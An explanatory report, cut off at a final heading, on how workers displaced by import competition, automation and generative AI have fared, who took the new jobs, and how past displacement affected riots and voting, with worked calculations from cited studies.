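The results compare an area whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with an average area. If each had 100,000 working-age residents in 2000, then by 2010 the more exposed area had lost about 800 more factory jobs than the average one and gained about 500 more jobs of other kinds. By 2019 it had lost 1,380 more factory jobs but gained 3,490 more other jobs, so its total employment had grown by 2,110 more than the average area's. Its population had also grown faster, and the share of residents with a job was still about one percentage point lower.

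The researchers then divided the change in employment by where people had been in 2000:

| Source of the change by 2019 | Workers per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|
| People under 18 in 2000 | +1,680 |
| Adults with no recorded job in 2000 | +1,040 |
| Existing workers who stopped working | −420 |
| Fewer workers arriving from other areas | −580 |
| Fewer workers leaving for other areas | +290 |
| Remainder, mainly workers passing the age of 64 | +100 |
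| Total | +2,110 |

Nearly all of the job growth came from people who had not been working in the United States in 2000. Some had still been at school, and many of the adults were immigrants who took their first American job in the exposed places. The young people began to arrive in large numbers around 2010, a decade after the factories started to shrink. The exposed places had not started out with more children than other places, so Autor and colleagues conclude that the change in the local economy drew young people in or kept them there.

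### How many of the new jobs went to factory workers

Former factory workers do not have a line in the table because a move from a factory to a local shop leaves total employment unchanged. The import shock caused a net move of only about 200 workers from local factories to other local jobs. That is

200 ÷ 1,380 ≈ 14% of the lost factory jobs
200 ÷ 3,490 ≈ 6% of the added jobs

These are the closest figures in this research to a capture rate and a capture share, but neither is exact. The 14% is probably too low for displaced workers, because about 750 of the 1,380 lost factory jobs were ones that young people would have started but did not, so their loss displaced nobody. The 200 moves equal about a third of the remaining 630. But some of the 200 probably filled existing vacancies, which a strict capture rate excludes.

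The 6% figure is harder to explain away, because even if twice as many factory workers had moved, they would have filled only about one in nine of the additional jobs.

Autor and colleagues also followed the original factory workers separately, and at first sight the result looks much better. In an area with exposure one standard deviation above average, these workers were 2.49 percentage points more likely to have a local job outside manufacturing. They were 1.19 points less likely to be in a local factory and 1.63 points less likely to be working in another area. The three changes nearly cancel out:

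2.49 − 1.19 − 1.63 = −0.33

By 2019, most of the extra factory workers who were displaced had other jobs. This is consistent with the small figure of 200. Manufacturing employed about 10.6% of working-age adults in 2000, or 10,600 people in the example, and 2.49% of 10,600 is about 260. Some of them had passed 64 by 2019, which may explain most of the difference between 260 and 200. Factory workers were a small part of the population, so even a noticeable rise in the number who changed sector could fill only a small share of the new jobs.

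In 2010, their employment was still about one percentage point lower than that of similar workers elsewhere, and many of the jobs they eventually found were worse. Factory workers who had earned little in 2000 became less likely to reach the best-paid third of jobs. Those from well-paying industries were more likely to end up in low-paying ones. The local recovery in employment hid the fact that many of these workers had not regained their earlier pay.

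The new jobs were mostly in hospitals, clinics, schools, supermarkets and restaurants, so hardly any would count as new work. About 62% of the net increase was in jobs that paid like the bottom third of American jobs in 2000. Women accounted for almost three-quarters of the net increase. Employment grew strongly among American-born Hispanic workers and immigrants, especially Asian graduates, but fell among American-born white and Black workers without degrees.

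The results by age appear to contradict this account. Workers over 40 gained far more of the additional employment than younger workers, even though people who had been children in 2000 were its largest source. This is partly because the adults who entered from outside work had aged. An immigrant who was 25 in 2000, for example, was 44 by 2019. The workforce also grew older because older workers who might once have moved away stayed, and fewer young white workers came in.

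Autor and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they did not test, for why losing factories led to so many service jobs. Former factory workers may have stayed and retired locally, and their state pensions and health insurance may have paid for more doctors, nurses and shop staff. Immigrants and young graduates may then have filled these jobs and brought children who needed schools.

### How far imports resemble automation

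Chinese competition and automation both reduce the need for factory workers, and a 50-year-old machine operator who loses a job to either faces similar difficulties. But imports take customers away from a local factory and may close it, whereas a factory that buys robots can cut its prices, win customers, and then offer some of its existing workers other jobs. German factories often did so after installing robots. The results on Chinese competition may therefore overstate the harm automation does to existing workers at firms that survive and grow.

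Evidence from import competition could also understate the harm from automation. Imports damaged particular towns, so a displaced worker could, in principle, look for similar work in a town that made other products. Software that takes over an office task can reduce demand for it almost everywhere, so a displaced worker may have nowhere to move where the same skills are needed.

Studies of automation and imports that compare areas can show how much more employment grew in exposed places than in others, but not whether automation or imports raised or lowered employment nationwide. Some of the extra service jobs in exposed places may have replaced jobs that would otherwise have appeared elsewhere.

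Entrants filled most of the replacement jobs in the trade case, and the German study of robots found the same pattern, although its estimates for services were imprecise.

### Why the change comes with new generations

*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) offers a theory of why some technological transitions happen mainly through existing workers changing occupation and others through new generations entering the workforce. In its model, existing workers can switch occupation straight away with the skills they have, and each new generation can learn different skills before it starts work. If old skills are useful in the growing occupations, many existing workers switch and most of the change is over within a few years. If they are not, few switch and pay in the growing occupations stays high, which leads young people to train for them. The transition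 is then slow and unequal while it lasts.

Adão and colleagues found signs of slow adjustment in rich countries. As new technology favoured occupations that depend on mental work, employment in them grew strongly among younger generations but not among older ones.

A short remaining career makes it less worthwhile for older workers to learn new skills. Suppose a course costs $30,000, including lost pay, and raises earnings by $4,000 a year. It takes seven and a half years to pay for itself. For someone of 25 who will retire at 65, the extra earnings come to

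40 × $4,000 = $160,000

but for someone of 60 they come to only $20,000, so the course loses money. The older worker may be just as able to learn and still be right to refuse. If the premium for new skills fades, as it seems to in new job titles, the point at which training stops being worthwhile comes even earlier.

Older workers could avoid some of these losses by moving to a place where employers still want their skills, but fewer people left the places hit by Chinese imports than left other places. Autor and colleagues mention several possible reasons. Moving costs money, and people depend on family and friends nearby. Housing also becomes cheaper in a declining town, which makes it harder for owners to sell and leave and easier for tenants to stay. Other places with similar jobs for a furniture worker may have been losing them to the same imports. The data do not show which of these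 reasons mattered most.

Age is not always a disadvantage, though. The American tax records suggest that young clerks also lose out when software takes over clerical work, although they have more time to recover.

Adjustment through new generations is also limited by how quickly people retire. If careers last 40 years and the workforce stays the same size, entrants replace about 2.5% of it each year. Suppose an extra fifth of each year's entrants choose a growing occupation. Its share of all jobs then rises by

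0.20 × 2.5% = 0.5 percentage points a year

or ten points in 20 years. Over five years, entrants replace at most 12.5% of the workforce. If a technology removed a fifth of all jobs in that time, retirement and changes in what young people choose could not absorb the loss, and many existing workers would have to move to other work or go without.

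## AI layoffs and AI-created jobs, 2022 to 2026

Generative AI has removed far fewer than a fifth of all jobs since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. In June 2026, the economists estimated AI's net effect at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the affected industries. Only a quarter of American workplaces were using AI by late 2026. Evidence about displaced workers is therefore recent and limited, and more of it covers the jobs they left than the jobs they found.

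### Losing an exposed job and losing a job to AI

Goldman's figure of 208,000 includes only job cuts that companies attributed to AI. It leaves out jobs lost when a firm stops hiring or doesn't replace workers who leave. It may also include layoffs that had little to do with AI. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, an advocacy group's review of 28 studies, argues that some companies cut staff because they had hired too many people during the pandemic or wanted to impress investors, and then blamed AI.

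Layoff announcements that cite AI appear to be a poor measure of what the technology does, because the monthly counts vary so widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month. Five months later, in October, it counted 1,265. AI's usefulness can't have fallen that much in that time, so a few large announcements, and what companies found it convenient to say, must explain much of the change.

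Researchers often study people who have lost AI-exposed jobs, meaning jobs with many tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not AI caused the loss. This group would include a customer service agent whose employer went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI.

A rough calculation shows how different the two groups may be. About 7.4 million Americans lost jobs through displacement between 2023 and 2025, or some 2.5 million a year. In 2025, employers attributed 54,836 announced cuts to AI, according to Hong (2026), in *'AI rebounding'*. Suppose a quarter of the year's displaced workers had been in exposed jobs, and all of the announced cuts fell on them. The share who lost their jobs to AI would then be

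54,836 ÷ (0.25 × 2,470,000) ≈ 9%

The true share could be higher, because employers do not always give AI as the reason for layoffs. But most people who lost jobs exposed to AI in 2025 probably lost them for some other reason.

### The first displaced workers from exposed jobs

In October 2026 the Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei published the first results on how people who lost AI-exposed jobs have fared. He used the Displaced Worker Survey's records of more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after the job loss.

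Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before that, and were less likely to have a second job once they returned. According to the subheading of Lichtenberg's article, the jobs people find are also AI-exposed, but it doesn't give the share of workers for whom this is true. If many of them return to exposed work, they could be displaced again.

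These estimates are less solid than the 15,000 suggests, because that figure covers ten years of job losses in every kind of occupation. If the losses were spread evenly and a quarter came from exposed jobs, the number of people from exposed jobs in 2025 would be about

15,000 ÷ 10 × 0.25 = 375

Splitting that number by age leaves perhaps 200 people in each group, so a two-week difference between the groups could easily be chance. The one-year figure is even less reliable. The interviews took place in January 2026, so only people who lost their jobs at the very start of 2025 could have been followed for a full year. The figure must be based on very few people, on earlier layoffs or on a statistical projection.

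The delay may also have more than one cause. According to the Miami Herald, Goldman has found about 450,000 fewer job openings than in 2019 in the office occupations where AI could most easily replace people, and about 300,000 more in health care, food preparation and maintenance. A laid-off office supervisor would therefore have trouble finding similar work regardless of why the last job ended. AI probably accounts for some of the drop in office openings, but a general slowdown in office hiring would also lengthen job searches.

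### Goldman's study of earlier technologies

Mei described the effects as similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology, which he and Jessica Rindels had studied in April 2026. They followed more than 20,000 Americans, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s, and identified the occupations that had lost the most employment to technology in each decade since 1980. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the main results in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*.

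Workers who lost jobs in these occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their pay fell by over 3% more. Over ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. About half of the shortfall seems to come from losing any job, and the other half from losing one in an occupation that technology is shrinking. These workers tended to move into more routine jobs that needed less analysis and less dealing with people, which left them exposed to further automation.

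Young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the others. They changed occupations more readily and moved into analytical work more often. Among people who took vocational or technical courses within three years of losing their jobs, wages grew about 2 percentage points more over the decade, but these people had chosen to train, so the courses may not account for all of the difference.

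AI layoffs have been few so far, but the study gives a reason to expect more in a recession. Firms have tended to shed routine jobs in recessions, when pressure to cut costs is greatest. Relative to other displaced workers, those who lost jobs to technology in a recession were unemployed for about three more weeks and were 5 percentage points more likely to leave the labour force. Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects AI layoffs to follow the same pattern, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000. That is only one month, but if a recession follows, the January 2028 survey should include many more people who lost exposed jobs.

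### Clerks, call-centre workers and people asked back

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) rates workers in each of 356 occupations on how well they could cope with having to change jobs. Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million (71%) were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of all the workers covered, were in highly exposed occupations with low capacity to adapt. Most of these did clerical and administrative work.

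This seems to conflict with Goldman's finding that people from exposed jobs took longer to find work. The layoffs may have fallen mainly on the 6.1 million, or people with transferable skills may also have taken longer because their whole field was hiring less. The index measures what workers bring to a job search but doesn't measure how many employers are looking for them. A lawyer and a payroll clerk may both do exposed work, and the lawyer would normally change jobs more easily, but that advantage shrinks if many lawyers are looking at once.

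Call-centre work is also highly exposed to AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, the losses should appear early in the Philippines and India, where many people work in call centres and similar services. According to his figures, quoted in Fortune, call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and reached about 2 million. He also points to falling unemployment in both countries.

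These figures do not show that call-centre workers are safe everywhere. Employment in the Philippines could have grown partly because companies moved work there from richer countries. In that case, some agents in those countries would have lost their jobs to cheaper labour rather than to software. The figures also do not show where agents go when they leave, because an agent who becomes a worse-paid shop assistant does not raise the unemployment rate.

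A few displaced workers get their old jobs back. Among American hiring managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI, 32% told the recruitment firm Robert Half that they later had to reinstate the same or similar ones. Hong gives the example of Klarna, a Swedish payments company that relied heavily on chatbots and then began recruiting human customer service staff again. Reinstated positions do not necessarily go to the people who lost them.

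In a survey by SHL, a company that sells tests for assessing employees, 19.1% of American respondents said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had then asked them to return. That share of the roughly 145 million workers covered by Manning and Aguirre's index would be nearly 28 million people, almost four times the number displaced from their jobs for any reason from 2023 to 2025. The respondents therefore cannot have been describing layoffs in the usual sense.

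### Young people who are not hired

Goldman's results cover only people who had a job to lose. At Stanford, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, which also show the effect of jobs that employers never filled. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations with workers of the same age in the other three-fifths. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the first group and grew by about 10% in the second. The gap is

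1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

so young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier the gap had been 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employers seem to have produced it mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them.

The 19% does not mean that one young person in five lost a job or failed to find one. If a graduate who would have become a junior programmer becomes a hospital administrator instead, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, and the gap counts the change twice. Suppose 40% of the young workers in the data had been in the exposed occupations at the start. Their total employment would then have changed by

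0.40 × (−11%) + 0.60 × 10% = +1.6%

On this assumption, slightly more young people had jobs at the end than at the beginning. The calculation does not show whether the jobs were as good or whether employment kept up with the number of people looking for work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some reasons to suspect AI. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment has been flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the difference in trends began before generative AI was widely used, and ADP's records show a larger gap than national surveys do.

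The strongest test would compare young and experienced workers within the same firm, so that a firm's general troubles could not explain the result. The 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) made this comparison and found a 16% relative decline in young workers' employment. In the 2026 version, such estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on the statistical method, which makes it harder to be sure how much of the gap is due to AI.

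### Whether this breaks the older pattern

In the cases from telephone exchanges to German car plants, young people took most of the replacement jobs while existing workers stayed put or lost out. The Stanford results seem to only partly reverse this pattern. Employers have often shrunk an occupation by hiring fewer beginners. The dial telephone removed at least half of young women's operator jobs, a far larger drop than 11%, but young women found other work, mostly in offices and restaurants. The 10% growth in less exposed jobs suggests that young Americans are also moving into other work. Goldman also found that students are increasingly choosing subjects that lead to less exposed jobs.

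Some early-career workers still enter the new occupations. LinkedIn (2026) reports that the fastest-growing job titles among people starting their careers include technical roles in AI, and gives the example of a 24-year-old AI engineer at a healthcare start-up who graduated in 2023.

The kind of job closing to beginners has changed. Since 1980, new job titles have appeared mainly in well-paid professions, and young graduates have been the most likely to hold them. Occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, are in the same part of the labour market. In 1930, a young woman who could not become a telephone operator might become a typist on similar pay. A graduate who cannot become a junior programmer today may find that the growing occupations are in care or catering.

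The revised Stanford study found that young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment grew in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. A junior programmer gets that practice by spending a few years on simple tasks. If AI does those tasks, employers save money at first but may later have too few experienced workers. No single employer has much reason to prevent this, since a trained junior can leave for a competitor. This is still a prediction, because a 22-year-old who couldn't find work in 2023 was 25 in 2026, and it is too early to see the effect on a whole career.

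### Studies that find little effect

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI chatbots had changed little by the end of 2024. Its surveys, conducted with Statistics Denmark, covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, office clerks and software developers. The latest survey included 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The study linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

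The average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of more than 2% in either direction. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not reduced their hiring of young people more than other workplaces.

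This is some evidence against the view that AI caused the decline in young people's employment, since the firms that use AI most should then have cut young workers the most. But the comparison could miss an effect for two reasons. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, so the study compares more use with less rather than with none. The records also end in December 2024, before AI could carry out long tasks on its own. In the United States, the gap for young workers grew by four percentage points between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

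American studies have also found little sign of harm. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. This need not mean that anyone got a raise. Imagine a firm with 90 experienced workers on $80,000 and ten juniors on $50,000, whose average pay is $77,000. If it keeps only five junior posts, average pay rises by 1.8%:

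(90 × $80,000 + 5 × $50,000) ÷ 95 ≈ $78,400

Nobody earns more than before. A rise in average earnings is therefore compatible with fewer openings for beginners.

*How Much Labour Displacement* (2026) examines how much harm could go unnoticed in studies of this kind. Across 686 American occupations, employment growth from May 2022 to May 2025 was slightly lower in those more exposed to AI, but the estimate was not clearly different from zero. The same test for 2016 to 2019, before generative AI, gave a slightly larger estimate in the opposite direction. Ordinary variation between occupations is therefore at least as large as the effect under study, and the paper's estimates of displacement range from none to a good deal.

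### Changes in work that pay does not show

The Danish survey also provides rare data on new tasks as they appear. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the tools at workplaces that did not promote them, compared with about 17% where the employer was actively involved. The tasks included drafting material with AI, checking its output and writing rules for its use. Some went to people who had never used a chatbot. As in the German factories, these workers already had jobs, so their new tasks would not appear in any count of newly created jobs.

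Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation since the tools arrived. Most of the additional moves were into IT support and office work, where formal qualifications matter less. The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people into new fields by giving them access to expertise they lack. That could help displaced workers too, but the people in the study mostly moved from one job to another. Early users may also be ambitious people who would have moved anyway.

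### Who takes the jobs that AI creates

AI has created 1.3 million new roles worldwide, such as AI engineers and data annotators, and more than 600,000 jobs in data centres, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026), which uses LinkedIn data. But nobody has published what share of any of these jobs went to displaced workers. The available figures show what people in these jobs did before, but not whether they had been laid off.

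Most people who enter technical AI jobs come from related technical jobs. Fortune (2019) reported that AI specialists had most commonly been software engineers, data scientists, research assistants or data engineers, though some had perhaps only updated their job title. *Need a new job?* reports that people entering one of the technical AI roles on LinkedIn's 2026 list of fast-growing jobs had still usually been data scientists, software engineers or machine learning engineers, and that employers wanted about three years' experience. Some of the software engineers may have been laid off, since their occupation is exposed to automation, but these lists of previous jobs don't distinguish them from engineers who were hired away by a competitor.

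These jobs are also hard to reach from outside. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, tracked AI workers who moved between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. In 2022, the top tenth of firms hiring these workers took 73% of them, up from 56% in 2010. The study covers only people who already had an AI job, so it cannot show how many newcomers got one.

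Data annotation is the clearest case of a new job that takes people from exposed occupations. Annotators label and check the material that developers use to train AI models. They often come from editorial, content and research work, according to *LinkedIn's Rising Jobs Report Shows the Promise-and Limits-of AI*, and Outlook Business' *AI Roles Lead LinkedIn's Fastest-Growing Jobs in 2026* lists copywriting and content marketing among their usual skills. A copywriter who has lost work to AI could plausibly end up there. The pay is far lower than in the technical jobs:

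| | Median advertised pay, 2026 | Who gets the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| "Member of technical staff", a common title in AI laboratories | $223,000 | 82% of those hired in 2025 were men |
| Data annotator | $51,000 | About equal numbers of men and women |

The figures are LinkedIn's, as reported in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). Clerical workers are the largest group with low capacity to adapt, and they are mostly women, so the better-paid new jobs are going largely to a different group.

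Building data centres has created more American jobs than any other part of the AI boom. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the normal trend in construction. Comparing this with the 208,000 layoffs does not show whether AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed, because Goldman's figure is an estimate of growth above a trend, the layoff figure counts only cuts that companies blamed on AI, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

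There appears to be no direct evidence on what jobs these construction workers held before. Most were probably already electricians, pipefitters or builders, because a laid-off customer service agent would need years of training to wire a substation. If so, office workers could gain only through a vacancy chain, in which an electrician leaves a local firm for a data centre and the firm eventually trains someone new. LinkedIn's list shows a similar pattern for the technicians who later run the equipment, who typically came from jobs in information technology.

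### Whether AI will do the new tasks too

All of this assumes that new tasks will need people. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a new task restores demand for labour because people can at first do it better than machines. A telephone switch could connect calls but could not type, so it could not take over the growing amount of office work. A general AI model, however, can attempt a new task as soon as someone describes it. Some new tasks may therefore never become jobs, and others may provide jobs for only a few years.

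Recent progress gives this argument some force. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose someone starts an 18-month course. If the trend continued, the horizon would double five times before the course ended:

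27 hours × 2⁵ = 864 hours

or about five months of full-time work. Training has to stay useful for years to pay for itself, and someone choosing a course today has no good way of knowing which computer-based skills will last that long.

A time horizon does not measure how much of a job AI can do. When a model succeeds only half the time, someone has to check which attempts failed. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found progress on tasks that are hard to score, so people may not keep their advantage on them.

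AI research is a useful test because much of the best-paid new work is there. According to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI may have doubled the pace of research progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The effect of faster research on jobs is also unclear, since a company that gets twice as much from each researcher might hire fewer of them or more.

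New jobs also don't have to depend on things AI is bad at. Goldman Sachs points out that a million Americans work in pet care, nail salons, tutoring and athletic coaching, occupations that emerged over the past 30 years because people had more money to spend. Many customers will probably still want a person for these services even if a machine could provide them. This is a good reason to expect new jobs, but it doesn't do much to show that they'll suit a displaced accountant, who would have to start again in work that often pays much less.

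Beginners filled most of the new jobs after earlier changes in technology, but the new tasks that people keep in AI-exposed work may go to existing workers with long experience, provided they still have their jobs. Checking AI's output is easier for someone who has done the work. Hong reports that Ford hired and promoted 350 experienced engineers in June 2026 after its AI tools for quality control had disappointed. Of the hiring managers who told Robert Half that they had reinstated positions, 38% said the work had needed more human oversight than they expected.

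## How displacement has changed unrest and voting

Workers who lose out from new technology can riot, switch their vote or stop voting. English workers rioted against textile machines in Lancashire in 1779 and again in the Luddite risings of 1811 to 1813, as Frey, Berger and Chen recount in *Political machinery* (2018). Few people could vote at the time. The farm riots that began in 1830 are better documented, and economists have estimated how much machines contributed to them.

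### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Before threshing machines, farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by beating grain out of its husks by hand. Horse-driven machines made each worker about five times as productive. Women and boys operated them, so the men who had threshed by hand did not get the work that remained. Between 1830 and 1832, farm workers and village craftsmen in 45 counties took part in more than 3,000 riots, arson attacks and other disturbances. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

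In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, and added machines described in farming surveys of the time. Among the 9,674 parishes they compared, riots broke out in 13.6% of those with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with at least one.

This comparison does not show that machines caused the riots. Farmers may have avoided buying them where they feared trouble, or bought them in places that were restless for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early machines paid only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes on clay had a similar share of farm workers and had seen about as much unrest before 1830, but they had fewer machines and, when the riots came, fewer riots. A parish entirely on heavy soil had on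 average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil. If machines explain the whole difference in riots, each recorded machine caused

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots

That is hard to take literally when the average parish had 0.3 riots. The likely reason is that most machines never appeared in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes (11%) had advertised one. If the records capture about 11% of machines everywhere, the effect per machine is closer to

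6.4 × 0.11 ≈ 0.7 riots

which would still make machines a major cause. They were not the only one. The harvest had been poor, news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived, and riots spread from village to village.

The new machines seem to have led to fewer riots where displaced workers could find other work nearby, even if the machines had not created that work. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half, probably because labourers there could leave for the town. The link was also weaker where less of the common land had been fenced off, since villagers could still keep a cow or a few sheep on it. These two comparisons do not use the differences in soil, so they are less reliable than the main result.

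The riots may have slowed the spread of technology. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that farmers adopted new technology more slowly for decades in areas where riots had occurred, and that patenting slowed there too. The published article mentions neither result in its abstract or conclusions, so they are probably weaker findings.

### Computerised machine tools and lost confidence

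Pollsters asked American metalworkers about their politics in the 1970s and 1980s, as computer numerical control (CNC) spread. Skilled machinists had previously guided lathes and grinding machines by hand, and CNC replaced much of that skill with motors, sensors and a program. *The Political Fallout of Machine Tool Automation in the Mid-20th-Century United States* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2024) examines how workers' politics changed during this shift.

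They calculated each metal industry's exposure from the tools it owned in 1958, before CNC, and how far manufacturers had since computerised each type. Suppose lathes made up half the value of an industry's tools and presses the other half. If 40% of lathes and 10% of presses were now computerised, the industry's exposure would be 25%.

The General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, asks people how much confidence they have in the people who run 12 institutions, including Congress, the press, major companies and trade unions. In a draft of the chapter, Boustan and colleagues compare metalworkers whose industries differed by 10 percentage points in exposure, roughly the gap between the most and least exposed metal industries in 1990. Workers in the more exposed industries had confidence 3.6 points lower and were 11 to 13 points less likely to call themselves Democrats.

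Only 9% of American adults worked in metal manufacturing in 1970. If exposure had risen by 10 points for all of them, it would account for

0.09 × 3.6 ≈ 0.3 points

of a 10-point fall in national confidence, or about 3%, and for about 6% of the national decline in identification with the Democrats. Boustan and colleagues think that other kinds of automation added to this, but the Vietnam War, Watergate and the conflict over civil rights probably mattered far more.

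The survey results cover only people who still worked in these industries, so workers who kept their jobs lost confidence too. Total employment held up in the most exposed areas, but many displaced workers took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Those who kept their jobs may have seen this happen to former colleagues.

The evidence on votes is less reliable. According to the published chapter, third-party candidates gained votes in the South and turnout fell there. In the draft, third parties also gained in the South, but so did Republicans, and turnout fell outside the South instead. The regional pattern evidently depends on details of the method.

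### Robots and the 2016 presidential election

Frey and colleagues compared results in 3,108 counties in 2012 and 2016 to find out whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump. They used each area's mix of industries to estimate how many robots it had gained between 2011 and 2015. For each additional robot per 1,000 workers, the Republican share of the two-party vote rose by an extra 2.0 percentage points.

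Much of that difference had other causes, since areas with more robots also had fewer graduates and higher unemployment. When the researchers adjusted for such differences and compared counties only within the same state, the effect fell to 0.5 points. It rose to 1.3 points when they predicted robots from each area's industries in 1980, which should reduce the influence of recent local slumps. A county with many robots (the 75th percentile) had gained 0.66 more per 1,000 workers than one with few (the 25th percentile), so even the higher estimate implies a difference of only

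1.3 × 0.66 ≈ 0.9 points

The researchers also tried predicting robot use in America from robot use in ten European countries. With every adjustment included, the estimated effect was 6.8 points with a standard error of 5.9, which is too imprecise to be useful.

Small effects can matter in a close election. Frey and colleagues calculated from their 1.3-point estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won if the number of robots had barely grown. The table shows their result for the three additional states she would have won, and the last column shows the same calculation using the 0.5-point estimate.

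| Republican lead, in percentage points | Actual result | 95% less robot growth, 1.3-point estimate | 95% less robot growth, 0.5-point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −3.75 | −1.43 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.34 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.42 |

In this calculation, Clinton wins only because she carries Pennsylvania by a hundredth of a percentage point. If she had lost Pennsylvania, Trump would still have won by 280 electoral votes to 258. With the lower estimate, Michigan is the only state he won that would have gone to Clinton. Robots probably helped Trump in industrial areas, but the study cannot establish that they decided the election.

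County results also do not show who changed their vote. It could have been displaced workers, colleagues who feared they would be next, or shopkeepers who had lost customers.

### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

Surveys of individual voters can get closer to the answer, but a person's current job is a poor guide to how much robots have affected them, since someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now be a security guard. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore used each voter's education and background to estimate what work they would probably have done in their region before robots spread. They combined this estimate with measures of how easily machines could do that work and how quickly the country was adopting robots.

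A study by researchers at Bocconi University covers 13 Western European countries from 1999 to 2015. People with high exposure to automation (the 75th percentile) were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people with low exposure (the 25th percentile), according to the university's summary. That gap is large relative to average support for these parties, which was about 5%. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

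This measure of exposure relies partly on traits, such as education, that affect how people vote for other reasons. Differences in how fast countries adopted robots help separate the effect of robots from the effects of those traits, though perhaps not completely. The result held when Anelli and colleagues adjusted for hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status. If robots themselves make people more hostile or fearful, those adjustments remove part of robots' effect, so the estimate is too low.

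### Chinese imports and Congress

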